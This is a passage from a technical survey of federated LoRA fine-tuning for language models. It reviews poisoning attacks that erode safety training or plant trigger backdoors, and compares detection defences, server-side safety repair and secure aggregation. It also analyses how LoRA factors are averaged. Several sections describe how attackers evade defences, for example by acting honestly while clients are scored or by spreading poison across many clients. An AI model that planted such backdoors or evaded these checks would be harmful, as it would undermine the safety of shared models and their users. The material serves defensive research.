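$$s = \sigma(a^{\top}\tilde{x} + c),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result $s$ is the estimated probability that the client is malicious. The weights $a$ and the constant $c$ come from training on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates before the federation starts. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight in the average.

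The probe has three variants. Client-Level scores the final update a client sends. Step-Level scores the client's update after each of its ten local training steps. Shadow-Level scores a second set of LoRA factors that each client trains and that never enters the shared model. The tests used the same kind of federation as Ye and colleagues, with ten clients, three of which take part in each round. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails.

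| Malicious clients | Method | Safe by rule | Safe by MD-Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Plain average | 90.77 | 75.77 |
| 20% | Plain average | 60.77 | 20.77 |
| 30% | Plain average | 51.73 | 14.81 |
| 30% | MultiKrum | 60.19 | 20.58 |
| 30% | Client-Level | 84.42 | 65.96 |
| 30% | Step-Level | 88.85 | 76.35 |
| 30% | Shadow-Level | 91.92 | 77.12 |

This is compatible with what Ye and colleagues saw, because updates that are hard to tell apart by distance can still differ consistently in one direction. Suppose each update has 10,000 coordinates, and honest updates vary around zero in every coordinate with a standard deviation of 1. Malicious updates vary in the same way, except that their first coordinate is centred on 5. The distance between two honest updates is then typically 141.4, and the distance between an honest update and a malicious one is typically 141.5. Chance variation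 in these distances is about ten times the difference between them, so a rule that relies on distance cannot tell the two kinds apart. But a classifier that only checks whether the first coordinate is above 2.5 is right about 99.4% of the time.

The probe needs labels because the directions that separate malicious from honest updates are not known in advance. *Safe-FedLLM* illustrates the separation with a plot that also uses the labels to choose its directions. This is weak evidence, because when updates have more coordinates than there are examples, some direction can separate even randomly labelled groups. The detection rates on new updates are stronger evidence. With 30% malicious clients, Client-Level caught all of them on Llama 3.1 8B and wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 7.5% of honest clients, depending on the datasets. With 50% malicious clients, it wrongly flagged up to 17% of honest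 clients.

### What the probe assumes

Shadow-Level has the best results, with almost no detection errors, but it relies on the client to maintain the second set of factors. A malicious client could train that set on harmless data and the main set on harmful data, and pass the check. Step-Level has a milder version of this problem because it needs intermediate updates, which clients do not send in ordinary federated averaging. Only Client-Level works entirely from what the server already receives.

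Client-Level is also less reliable across models. *Safe-FedLLM* reports that on Qwen2.5-7B, with LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails and 30% malicious clients, Client-Level scored 69.04 on the rule-based test and Step-Level scored 70.38. The older defence DnC scored 80.58, almost 20 points above plain averaging. Both variants beat every older rule with the other three combinations of datasets. Ye and colleagues reported that classical defences failed on Llama2-7B, but the DnC result means that this failure is evidently not universal.

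The probe also requires all clients to start from the same random LoRA factors that the server used when it trained the probe, and a probe for one model may not work on another. The probe's precision falls as training changes the shared model, so for Client-Level and Step-Level the server stops updating the clients' scores after 20 of the 100 rounds. A client could behave honestly for those 20 rounds and then switch to harmful data without losing its good score.

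It is unknown how well the probe would detect a new kind of attack. Its training and test examples come from different parts of the same four datasets, and *Safe-FedLLM* reports no test on an attack missing from the training examples. One attack that could be used for such a test is in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), where malicious clients train on refusals about a chosen topic, such as lawyers or the Democratic Party, until the shared model refuses requests about it. This attack makes the model refuse more, whereas the probe was trained to recognize updates that make it refuse less. The malicious updates also may not stand out, because the honest clients in that experiment trained on some refusals too, as part of normal safety training.

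### Detection without labelled attacks

Two newer methods are designed to work without labels. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses only changes to the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a model and hold a tiny share of its parameters. The server compares each client's changes with the median over all clients seen so far. If the clients fall into two groups rather than one, it drops the group that deviates more. In tests with 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, this lowered the model's prediction error more than six other defences did.

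The test was easier than Ye and colleagues' because the malicious clients trained on wrong words, which damages the model generally, instead of fluent harmful answers. Li and colleagues also exclude attackers who imitate honest clients' changes to the normalization layers. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning freezes these layers, so the server would have nothing to compare unless clients trained them as well.

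*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that malicious clients may send updates that are too similar. Clients planting the same backdoor, or hidden response to a trigger, share a goal, while honest clients have varied data. The server links every pair of clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction. It then describes each client by its position in this network and removes those that do not fit the largest group. In one recorded round, the four malicious clients were all linked to each other and the six honest ones had no links. The server kept the honest clients because their lack of links made them similar to each other.

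With 4 of 10 clients malicious and all of them taking part in every round, the method caught 95.5% of malicious updates on average and wrongly removed 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME and FreqFed, two older defences that cluster the updates directly, caught only 16% and 23% of malicious updates and removed about half of the honest ones. This is worse than removing clients at random, which would remove both kinds at the same rate. A plausible reason is that the malicious updates formed the tightest cluster, so the server treated them as the normal ones.

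These results warrant caution because the models Chen and colleagues trained were barely usable. Their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, was 353 with the new defence and over 255,000 with plain averaging. Lower is better, and a working language model usually scores well below 100. The method also needs an honest majority and at least two malicious clients that agree, so it would miss a lone attacker, and a group could try to evade it by varying its data. The malicious clients in Ye and colleagues' work, which drew on two different collections of harmful answers, showed no such agreement.

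### Safety fine-tuning by the server

Ye and colleagues proposed repairing the model after federated training instead of looking for malicious clients. The server fine-tunes the shared model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of its own. Some pair a harmful request with a refusal, and the rest pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer so that the model doesn't refuse everything.

The examples can come from a public dataset, another language model, or the shared model itself. In the last case, the server asks the shared model to respond to harmful requests and includes a reminder about safety. In the test with BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat, the attack reduced the MD-Judge score to 25.96. Repair raised it to 44.23 with the public dataset, 84.23 with another model's examples, and 72.88 with the shared model's own. The last two scores are higher than the 66.15 the federation reached without malicious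 clients. Helpfulness stayed about the same, except that it fell from 4.14 to 3.73 when the shared model wrote its own examples. The abstract puts the largest safety gain at 69 points, but the main results include one of 71.7.

Adding a classical defence during training made little difference. After the repair, models trained with the six classical defences scored between 82.31 and 88.08 on MD-Judge, compared with 84.23 for plain averaging. For this attack, the server apparently does not need to identify the malicious clients.

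A backdoor would be harder to repair, because the server does not know the trigger and cannot include it in the repair set. The model could learn to refuse every harmful request in that set and still comply when the trigger appears. Evidence from non-federated training is mixed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive safety training as inconclusive.

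### Honest clients with harmful data

Honest clients may also hold harmful text without knowing it, for example in chat logs or web data. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FedDetox*, call this unintended poisoning. They began with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and complied with 10.8% of AdvBench requests. Ten clients then trained it to prefer some responses over others, using about 16,000 prompts, of which 40% were harmful and had the unsafe response marked as the better one. Compliance rose to 30.8%. Unlike the Llama2-7B experiment, this one shows federated fine-tuning eroding existing safety training.

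The remedy is a small classifier that runs on the client's device and checks each prompt before training. It has 25 million parameters and was trained to imitate a much larger safety model. If it flags a prompt, the client keeps the prompt but makes a refusal the preferred response. This reduced compliance to 14.0%. Discarding the flagged examples instead gave 25.6%, so most of the benefit came from training the model to refuse harmful prompts. The filter only partly restored accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Accuracy was 45.8% after training on clean data, 33.9% after poisoning and 38.9% with the filter.

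A malicious client could switch the filter off, so it protects only against accidents. The filter also checks for dangerous prompts, so it would probably miss a backdoor attached to harmless questions.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studies such backdoors, where an attacker never joins the federation but plants poisoned examples in public or crowd-sourced data that honest clients later use. Zhao, Hu and Liu fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2, on general-knowledge questions with ten clients. The trigger was either an ordinary word or a meaningless string of letters.

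When every client's data contained 2% poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on more than 70% of questions with the trigger. At 6%, it worked on about 95%. Accuracy on normal questions dropped only slightly.

Spreading poisoned data across more clients seems to help the attacker. When one client had 10% poisoned data and the other nine had none, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. With four such clients, it worked more than 60% of the time. It worked even more often when all ten clients had 2% poisoned data, although, if all clients hold equal amounts of data, this lowers the poisoned share of the total from 4% to 2%.

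Zhao and colleagues explain this by treating the backdoor as a weak signal. Each affected client's update combines the change from its ordinary data, some noise, and a small push toward the backdoor. The pushes all point the same way, so they add up in the average, while the noise partly cancels. To measure the signal's relative strength, they split the combined update into a part along the backdoor direction and a remainder, then divided the squared length of the first by that of the second. The ratio rose quickly in early rounds, peaked, and then declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples produce little error and so change the model little, which makes affected clients look increasingly like clean ones. The server cannot use this ratio to detect the attack, because estimating the backdoor direction requires knowing which clients are affected.

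### When classical defences still work

In the same paper's experiments, Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had any poisoned data. They lowered accuracy on normal questions by only 1% to 2% on average. A third defence, FoundationFL, did not work well even when a minority of clients were affected, and all three failed once affected clients were in the majority. These results support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract, which describes existing defences as fundamentally ineffective against dispersed backdoors.

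Zhao and colleagues' good result for FreqFed conflicts with the 23% detection rate that Chen and colleagues found with 4 of 10 clients malicious. Zhao and colleagues gave all clients similar data, so the clean updates probably lay close together, while Chen and colleagues gave clients texts of different lengths and let the malicious ones poison half of their data and enlarge their updates. A method that keeps the largest cluster of updates should do better when the clean updates cluster together. But nobody has compared the two set-ups directly, and the models and tasks also differ.

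In practice, the limit of one half may be easy for an attacker to exceed. An attacker who plants examples in a popular public dataset could reach most clients at once without controlling any of them. Robust aggregation does not address this case even in principle, because clients that unknowingly train on poisoned data count as honest. If all the honest clients carry the backdoor, so does their average, and even a perfect aggregation rule would reproduce it.

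### Counting poisoned examples instead of clients

Most of these experiments describe the attacker's strength as a share of clients or data. Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

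The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning when Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Anthropic claims the pretraining result only for simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, and more complex behaviour might need more data.

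If the finding carries over to federated training, a threat model with a fixed fraction of malicious clients becomes misleading as federations grow. Suppose each client holds 500 examples. With 20% malicious clients, an attacker has 1,000 examples in a federation of 10 clients and 100,000 in one of 1,000. If an attack needs 250 examples in both cases, half of one client's data would be enough. That is 5% of all the data in the small federation and 0.05% in the large one, a share too small to count as a serious attack under most defences' threat models.

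However, averaging may prevent the finding from carrying over to federated training. In ordinary training, more clean data means more training steps, but it does not shrink the steps that contain poisoned examples. In federated averaging, a client's update has a weight of 1/10 in a round with 10 equal clients and 1/1,000 in a round with 1,000. If a federation grows by having more clients in every round, each poisoned example has less influence. If it grows by running more rounds with the same number of clients in each, the weight stays the same, so the near-constant count seems more likely to hold.

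No experiment here settles the matter. Souly and colleagues did not test federated training, and Zhao and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data in a federation of ten clients, so share and number rose together. Souly and colleagues did find that packing many poisoned examples into the same training batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include some poison. There may be a parallel in federated training, where poison in one client's data had less effect than poison spread over many clients.

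The fraction of clients that are Byzantine, meaning they send arbitrary updates, is still the right measure of that threat because the limits on robust aggregation depend on it. For poisoned data, a threat model should also state the number of poisoned examples and how many clients hold them. Tests with 20% to 50% malicious clients do not show whether a defence would detect a single client with a few hundred poisoned examples, or the same examples spread across hundreds of clients.

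### Secure aggregation

Many of these defences inspect each client's update, but federations often have reason to forbid that because an update can reveal a lot about the client's training data. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

The common version, which *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes, uses random masks that cancel out. Suppose three clients have the updates 5, 7 and 9. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the first and second clients agree on 100, the first and third on 40, and the second and third on 25, they send:

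- First client: 5 + 100 + 40 = 145
- Second client: 7 − 100 + 25 = −68
- Third client: 9 − 40 − 25 = −56

The server adds these up and gets 21, the correct sum, but it can't learn anything useful from the separate numbers. If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so clients also give each other pieces of the secrets behind their masks. The remaining clients can then help the server remove the masks that didn't cancel.

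Secure aggregation rules out most of the defences above, as the table shows. It also prevents the server from scoring each update by its effect on the model's loss.

| Defence | Works if the server sees only the sum? | Also depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Krum, median, trimmed mean | No | Enough clean clients in each round |
| *Safe-FedLLM*, Client-Level | No | Labelled examples of the attack |
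| *FedGraph* and *FedLNS* | No | A majority of honest clients |
| Filter on the client's device | Yes | Clients that run it as intended |
| Safety fine-tuning by the server | Yes | A trustworthy server, and no hidden trigger |

A compromise is to reveal a little more than the sum. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) presents a protocol that can still run Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing. The server learns certain distances between the clients' gradients and their mixtures, but not the gradients themselves. The guarantee requires more than three times as many clients as Byzantine ones, so a federation of ten can tolerate at most three. The tests included language model fine-tuning. But the protocol only makes distance-based rules private, and distance failed to expose the harmful answers in the experiments of Ye and colleagues.

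Server-side repair avoids this problem but requires clients to trust the server with the final model, because the standard protocol does not prevent the server from undermining the model's safety after aggregation. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) examines a dishonest server that plants a backdoor without having any client data. Secure aggregation did not stop the attack, because the combined gradients alone revealed enough about the clients' data to construct the poison.

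## Averaging LoRA updates that clients express in different coordinates

Most of the defences described so far treat a client's update as a single object that the server can compare with other updates and average. With LoRA, each client sends two thin factors, $B$ and $A$, and only their product changes the model. Averaging the factors separately gives a different result from averaging the products. The size of the difference depends partly on how each client splits its update into factors, even though that choice does not affect the client's own model.

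Pang and colleagues listed the alignment of updates as a new challenge, and this mismatch in coordinates is probably the clearest interpretation of that phrase. It is also the strongest candidate for a problem that arises only when federated learning is combined with LoRA, because it doesn't occur when a server averages full updates or when someone fine-tunes a model alone.

### Cross terms

Suppose $N$ clients hold equal amounts of data, and client $i$ ends a round with the factors $B_i$ and $A_i$. The correct average of their updates is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i B_iA_i$. The simplest method, FedIT, averages the two factors separately and multiplies the results:

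$$\bar{B}\bar{A} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i} B_iA_i + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i\neq j} B_iA_j .$$

The second sum consists of cross terms, which multiply one client's $B$ by another client's $A$. No client trained these pairs together. With 10 clients, there are 10 correct products and 90 cross terms, all with the same weight.

This sounds worse than it often is, because the cross terms resemble the correct products when the clients' factors are similar. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FedRot-LoRA*, write the error as

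$$\bar{B}\bar{A} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i B_iA_i = -\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}(B_i-B_j)(A_i-A_j).$$

A pair of clients contributes to the error only if they differ in both $A$ and $B$, so the error is zero if all clients have the same $A$ or all have the same $B$. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error compounds over successive rounds and grows as the clients' data become less alike.

### One update, many factorizations

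Clients can differ in both factors even when they have learned exactly the same thing. Let $R$ be a rotation, meaning an $r \times r$ matrix whose transpose undoes it. Then

$$(BR)(R^\top A) = BA,$$

so the factors $BR$ and $R^\top A$ describe the same update as $B$ and $A$. The columns of $B$ and the rows of $A$ act like a set of axes, and the update does not depend on which way the axes point. Rotations are only some of the possibilities. As Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Factor Aggregation*, point out, any invertible matrix $Q$ gives another valid pair, $BQ$ and $Q^{-1}A$.

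In the simplest example, each LoRA factor is a single number. One client has $B=2$ and $A=0.5$, and another has $B=1.5$ and $A=2/3$. Both products are 1, so the clients agree completely and the correct average is 1. If the server averages the factors separately, it gets 1.75 and 0.583, whose product is slightly wrong at about 1.02.

At rank 2, averaging the factors separately can erase the update entirely. If one client sends $(B, A)$ and another sends $(-B, -A)$, both have the update $BA$, because the minus signs cancel. But the averaged factors are both zero, so their product is zero instead of $BA$.

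Changing both signs at rank 2 amounts to a rotation by 180 degrees. For two clients with the same rank-2 update, whose factors differ by a rotation of angle $\theta$, the averaged factors keep a fraction $(1+\cos\theta)/2$ of the update:

| Angle between the clients' factors | Share of the update that survives |
| --- | --- |
| 10° | 99% |
| 30° | 93% |
| 60° | 75% |
| 90° | 50% |
| 180° | 0% |

Small rotations therefore do little damage, and the practical question is how far apart the clients' factors get.

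### What the shared starting point prevents

All clients start each round from the same factors, so they can't easily end up with opposite signs. The differences $B_i-B_j$ and $A_i-A_j$ come only from that round's local training. Short local training keeps the error small because the error depends on the product of these two differences. If clients move half as far, the error falls to about a quarter, while the update falls to about half.

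Local training also does not directly rotate the factors, because a rotation leaves the client's loss unchanged and the gradient therefore has no component in that direction. The factors can still rotate gradually as a side effect of long training on different data.

Classical networks have a related ambiguity, because reordering their hidden neurons does not change what they compute. This is one reason federated averaging needs a common starting point, which also helps with LoRA. LoRA adds a continuous range of equivalent factors and a multiplication after the averaging. The algebra is not specific to language, so federated LoRA training of an image model would have the same problem.

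One comparison suggests that the error can have little effect on accuracy. Chen, Liu and Zhu fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base on five language classification tests with three clients, each taking 10 local steps per round. Under strong label skew ($\alpha=0.1$), mean accuracy was 81.00% with plain factor averaging and 81.33% with FedEx-LoRA, which averages the updates exactly. Under moderate skew ($\alpha=0.5$), the figures were 88.42% and 88.43%, respectively. On two larger models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, exact averaging raised accuracy by about 0.7 points under strong skew.

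In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues had every client apply a random rotation to its factors before sending them. The rotations left each client's update unchanged, but accuracy on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 86.6% with plain averaging to 31.8%, about chance for its three classes. With three clients and independent random rotations, the cross terms cancel on average, and the server keeps only about a third of the correct update in each round.

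The test proves that factor averaging depends on the clients' coordinates, but not that ordinary training misaligns them this badly. The near-tie in the other experiment suggests that the misalignment is often milder.

### Freezing one factor

The error formula suggests an easy fix, which is to make all clients share one of the factors. FFA-LoRA freezes $A$ at its random starting value and trains only $B$. The average is then exact, because

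$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i B_iA = \bar{B}A .$$

This also halves the upload, but clients can no longer choose which features of the input the update responds to. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) analyses this in a linear model with rank-1 factors. If the frozen direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the correct one, training $B$ can only reduce the loss to about $\sin^2\theta$ times its initial value. At 30 degrees, about a quarter of the loss remains. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given target, so nearly all of the loss would remain.

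The effect seems much smaller in real models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, FFA-LoRA and plain averaging both scored 92.6% on a question-answering test with three clients. A pretrained model with a higher rank can presumably reach a good result through many different directions.

Chen, Guo and colleagues propose RoLoRA, in which all clients train $B$ with $A$ frozen in one round, train $A$ with the new $B$ frozen in the next, and keep alternating. Because all clients receive the same frozen factor from the server, averaging the trained factor gives the exact average of their updates in every round. In the linear model, RoLoRA reaches the target that FFA-LoRA misses. Each round trains only half of the parameters, which saves communication but may slow training. "Robust" in the paper's title means robust to having fewer trainable parameters and more clients, not to malicious clients.

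RoLoRA was unstable in some of the later tests by Zhang and colleagues. On MNLI it averaged 86.8% at rank 4 but 72.2% at rank 16, where the standard deviation over three runs was 21.5 points, so at least one run must have scored far below that average.

### Averaging the products

Other methods train both factors and have the server average the updates themselves. FlexLoRA multiplies each client's factors together, averages the resulting full-size matrices, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the best rank-$r$ approximation of the average. The decomposition splits a matrix into simple components ordered by size, and the server keeps the $r$ largest. The server needs this step because the average of $N$ rank-$r$ updates can have a rank of up to $Nr$, which is 200 for 50 clients at rank 4.

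FlexLoRA's average is therefore exact until the server reduces its rank, which discards part of it. FlexLoRA is also slow. In a timing comparison by Chen, Liu and Zhu, aggregation took 70.7 seconds with FlexLoRA and 1.3 seconds with plain averaging.

FLoRA avoids both the cut and the large matrices by stacking. The server puts the clients' $B$ factors side by side and their $A$ factors on top of each other:

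$$\begin{bmatrix} B_1 & B_2 & \cdots & B_N \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} A_1 \\ A_2 \\ \vdots \\ A_N\end{bmatrix} = \sum_i B_iA_i .$$

Dividing by $N$ gives the exact average. But each client has to download factors $N$ times as large, and it can't continue rank-$r$ training directly from them.

FedEx-LoRA averages the factors as usual and also sends a correction, the difference between the correct average and $\bar{B}\bar{A}$. Zhang and colleagues count this correction as a full-size matrix. Sending it in that form would undo most of LoRA's communication savings. The correction has rank at most $Nr$, so a server with few clients could send it much more compactly.

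Exact averaging may not always be best. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) argues that the extra rank adds components outside the space in which the clients trained, and that these components can themselves destabilize training.

In *FLoRG* (2026), each client trains a single thin matrix $A$, and the server averages the Gram matrices $A^\top A$. Rotating $A$ doesn't change $A^\top A$, so a client's choice of coordinates doesn't affect the average. The upload is less than half the usual size, but the client no longer has two independent factors to train.

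### FedRot-LoRA step by step

Zhang and colleagues keep plain factor averaging and have each client rotate its factors first. One round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current averaged factors, $A_{\text{ref}}$ and $B_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Each client trains both factors on its own data and gets $A_i$ and $B_i$.
3. The client finds the rotation that brings one of its factors as close as possible to the server's version. It uses $A$ in odd rounds and $B$ in even rounds.
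4. It weakens this rotation, in a step called soft rotation, and applies the result to both factors.
5. The server averages the rotated factors separately, as in FedIT.

In an odd round, step 3 means solving

$$\min_{R}\ \bigl\| R^\top A_i - A_{\text{ref}} \bigr\|_F^2 \quad\text{with}\quad R^\top R = I,\ \det R > 0,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has had a known solution since 1966. The client computes the small matrix $A_iA_{\text{ref}}^\top$ and its singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$. The best rotation is $R=UV^\top$, with one sign changed if necessary to exclude a reflection. In the example with opposite signs, a client holding $(-B,-A)$ that compares itself with $A$ finds $R=-I$ and sends $(B,A)$.

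Soft rotation is there because the server's factors are a poor reference early in training. The client mixes the best rotation with no rotation at all,

$$R' = (1-\lambda)I + \lambda R,$$

and uses the rotation nearest to $R'$. At $\lambda=0$ this is plain averaging, and at $\lambda=1$ it is full alignment. If two rank-2 clients with the same update differ by 90 degrees and one of them needs the whole correction, $\lambda=0.4$ turns its factors by about 34 degrees. The surviving share of the update rises from 50% to about 78%. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ worked best in the tests, and full alignment lowered accuracy on MNLI.

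The alignment adds little computation and doesn't change how much data the client sends. For a $d \times d$ weight matrix, it takes on the order of $dr^2+r^3$ operations, which is roughly 260,000 at width 4096 and rank 8. FlexLoRA's decomposition takes on the order of $d^3$, or 69 billion.

Rotation can't fix every mismatch. For example, the two clients with factors $(2, 0.5)$ and $(1.5, 2/3)$ differ in scale, and at rank 1 the only permitted rotation leaves the factors unchanged. Zhang and colleagues excluded general invertible matrices because they can produce badly unbalanced factors, but they tested alignment by rescaling alone. It scored 86.5% on MNLI, no better than plain averaging.

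### What the results support

The main tests used RoBERTa-Large at rank 4 on five language classification tasks with moderate label skew. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

| Method | 3 clients | 10 clients | 50 clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedIT (plain averaging) | 87.1 | 83.6 | 76.8 |
| FlexLoRA | 87.0 | 79.7 | 70.7 |
| FFA-LoRA | 84.5 | 82.6 | 77.2 |
| RoLoRA | 88.6 | 87.9 | 82.4 |
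| FedRot-LoRA | 89.3 | 88.2 | 87.3 |

With 3 or 10 clients, FedRot-LoRA is less than a point ahead of RoLoRA. With 50 clients, it is almost 5 points ahead of RoLoRA and more than 10 ahead of plain averaging.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to a smaller aggregation error, which fell by a factor of 9 to 27 in the tests with three clients. On two of the tasks, QNLI and MNLI, part of that drop came from FedRot-LoRA using a quarter of FedIT's learning rate, which shrinks the error by itself. On the three tasks with equal learning rates, the error fell by a factor of 9 to 16.

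The table also contains evidence against the explanation. FFA-LoRA has no aggregation error, and with 50 clients it did about as well as plain averaging. FlexLoRA averages the correct products before cutting the rank, and it did worse. Both methods have other handicaps, so this doesn't rule the explanation out, but removing the error is not enough to beat plain averaging. Rotation may also help by keeping each client's factors close to those of the previous round, so that training continues smoothly, whereas FlexLoRA gives clients newly computed factors every round.

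On MNLI with three clients, rotation improved on plain averaging by 1.6 points when the clients' data were nearly identical and by about 1 point when the data were skewed. The gain should have been larger with skewed data if differences in data were the main cause of misalignment.

The tests with Llama 3 8B covered school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The mathematics tests used three clients with similar data, and the programming tests used six clients, each with data in a different programming language.

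| Method | HumanEval | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedIT (plain averaging) | 28.8 | 42.9 |
| FlexLoRA | 29.3 | 35.2 |
| FFA-LoRA | 38.5 | 43.6 |
| RoLoRA | 29.5 | 34.4 |
| FedRot-LoRA | 40.9 | 44.4 |

FedRot-LoRA beat plain averaging by 12 points on programming, but FFA-LoRA achieved most of that gain by freezing one of the two LoRA factors. On mathematics, FedRot-LoRA's lead over FFA-LoRA was smaller than the variation between FedRot-LoRA's runs.

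The performance loss from misalignment seems to depend heavily on the set-up. It was negligible with three clients and short local training, and possibly large with 50 clients or very different tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with FedEx-LoRA or FLoRA, which average exactly without restricting the factors. That comparison would show more directly how much of the loss comes from the cross terms.

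For a private federation, the choice also depends on whether the method works with secure aggregation.

| Method | Exact average? | Works if the server sees only the sum? | Main price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedIT | No | Yes | Cross terms |
| FFA-LoRA | Yes | Yes | $A$ stays random |
| RoLoRA | Yes | Yes | One factor trains at a time |
| FlexLoRA | Until the rank is cut | No | Full-size matrices on the server |
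| FLoRA | Yes | No | Download grows with the number of clients |
| FedEx-LoRA | Yes | No | Extra download for the correction |
| FedRot-LoRA | No | Yes | A small computation on each client |

The methods that average products need each client's factors separately, because the sum of the factors doesn't determine the sum of the products. FedRot-LoRA can work with just the sums because clients rotate their own factors, but a malicious client can skip that step.

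### Why factors mislead a defence

Robust aggregation rules such as Krum and the geometric median depend on distances. If the server applies them to the factors, they measure distances between factors instead of between updates. The pairs $(B,A)$ and $(-B,-A)$ are far apart as factors but produce the same update. A defence that filters out distant factors could therefore exclude an honest client whose update is the same as everyone else's.

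Rotations also weaken the formal guarantee. An $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule keeps its error within a multiple of the spread of the honest inputs. If the inputs are factors, rotations increase this spread even when the clients agree on the update. The error is also measured from the wrong target, the honest mean of the factors. If two of four honest clients send $(B,A)$ and the other two send $(-B,-A)$, a rule with no error would return zero, although all four clients' updates equal $BA$.

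Rules that work on each coordinate separately, such as the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, have an additional weakness. They can give a different product if all clients rotate their factors in the same way. Plain averaging still gives the same product, and so does Krum, because the rotation doesn't change the distances between clients' factors.

Inspecting the LoRA factors separately can also miss harmful updates, because the factors affect the model only through their product. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) showed this in experiments.

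### What recent defences compare

Several defences examine only the factors. The probe in *Safe-FedLLM* uses the changes in $B$, which helps to explain why it requires all clients to start from the same random factors. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses $A$ instead, and reports that $A$ gives a stable signal of poisoning, while $B$ is more volatile and produces more false alarms. The two papers used different models and attacks, so each choice may work in its own set-up. But neither factor alone determines the update, and a signal that depends on the choice of factor may not carry over to another training method. Under FFA-LoRA, for instance, $A$ never changes, so it contains no signal.

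Some alignment methods affect security without being designed as defences. *Align Before Aggregation* (2026) gives a client less weight if the space spanned by its $A$ has rotated away from the space spanned by the server's $A$. This should make averaging more accurate, but it also reduces the influence of honest clients with unusual data, much as outlier removal does. A malicious client that stays within the server's space keeps its full weight.

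*Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026) compares clients' whole updates, each of which is the product of two LoRA factors. Its method, CLAIR, subtracts one client's adapted weights from another's, which cancels the frozen model and leaves the difference between their updates. CLAIR assumes that honest clients' updates share a common low-dimensional space. It estimates that space from all the pairs, then keeps the clients whose updates agree with most others' outside that space. Rotating a client's factors doesn't affect the result because their product stays the same.

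In the worst case, the guarantee requires an honest majority. It also assumes that every bad client differs from the honest ones outside the shared space, so a harmful change within that space could go undetected. As described, the method uses a lot of memory because it stacks a full-size difference for every pair of clients. Ten clients form 45 pairs, so a single 4096 by 4096 weight matrix requires about 755 million numbers. The only language experiment was a text-copying task.

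A method from October 2026 inspects products but averages factors. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, first have the server rebuild each client's change to the product,

$$U_i = s\,(B_iA_i - BA),$$

where $B$ and $A$ are the factors that the server sent out and $s$ is LoRA's scaling factor. The server then links each client to the clients with the most similar updates. These links form a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two members. A small neural network passes information along the links and tries to reconstruct them. Clients whose links it reconstructs poorly, or whose behaviour has changed since the previous round, get less weight.

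The server uses these weights to average the factors, so the result again contains cross terms. Even if the method detected every malicious client, the result would still be the product of the honest clients' averaged factors. It is also not entirely clear whether the experiments compared the rebuilt products or the factors. The paper's equations use the products, but it describes the experiments' input as the "flattened low-rank update", which could mean the factors.

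In the tests, seven clients, two of them malicious, trained small versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 to sort texts by topic. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 rounds. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are consistently similar to each other, and FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from its own clean data.

| Defence | AG News, Qwen | AG News, Llama | Yahoo, Qwen | Yahoo, Llama |
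| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiKrum | 85.68 | 89.16 | 54.13 | 62.52 |
| FoolsGold | 88.00 | 89.63 | 60.40 | 65.51 |
| FLTrust | 87.47 | 90.23 | 56.54 | 64.64 |
| Hypergraph method | 88.95 | 91.44 | 61.12 | 66.54 |

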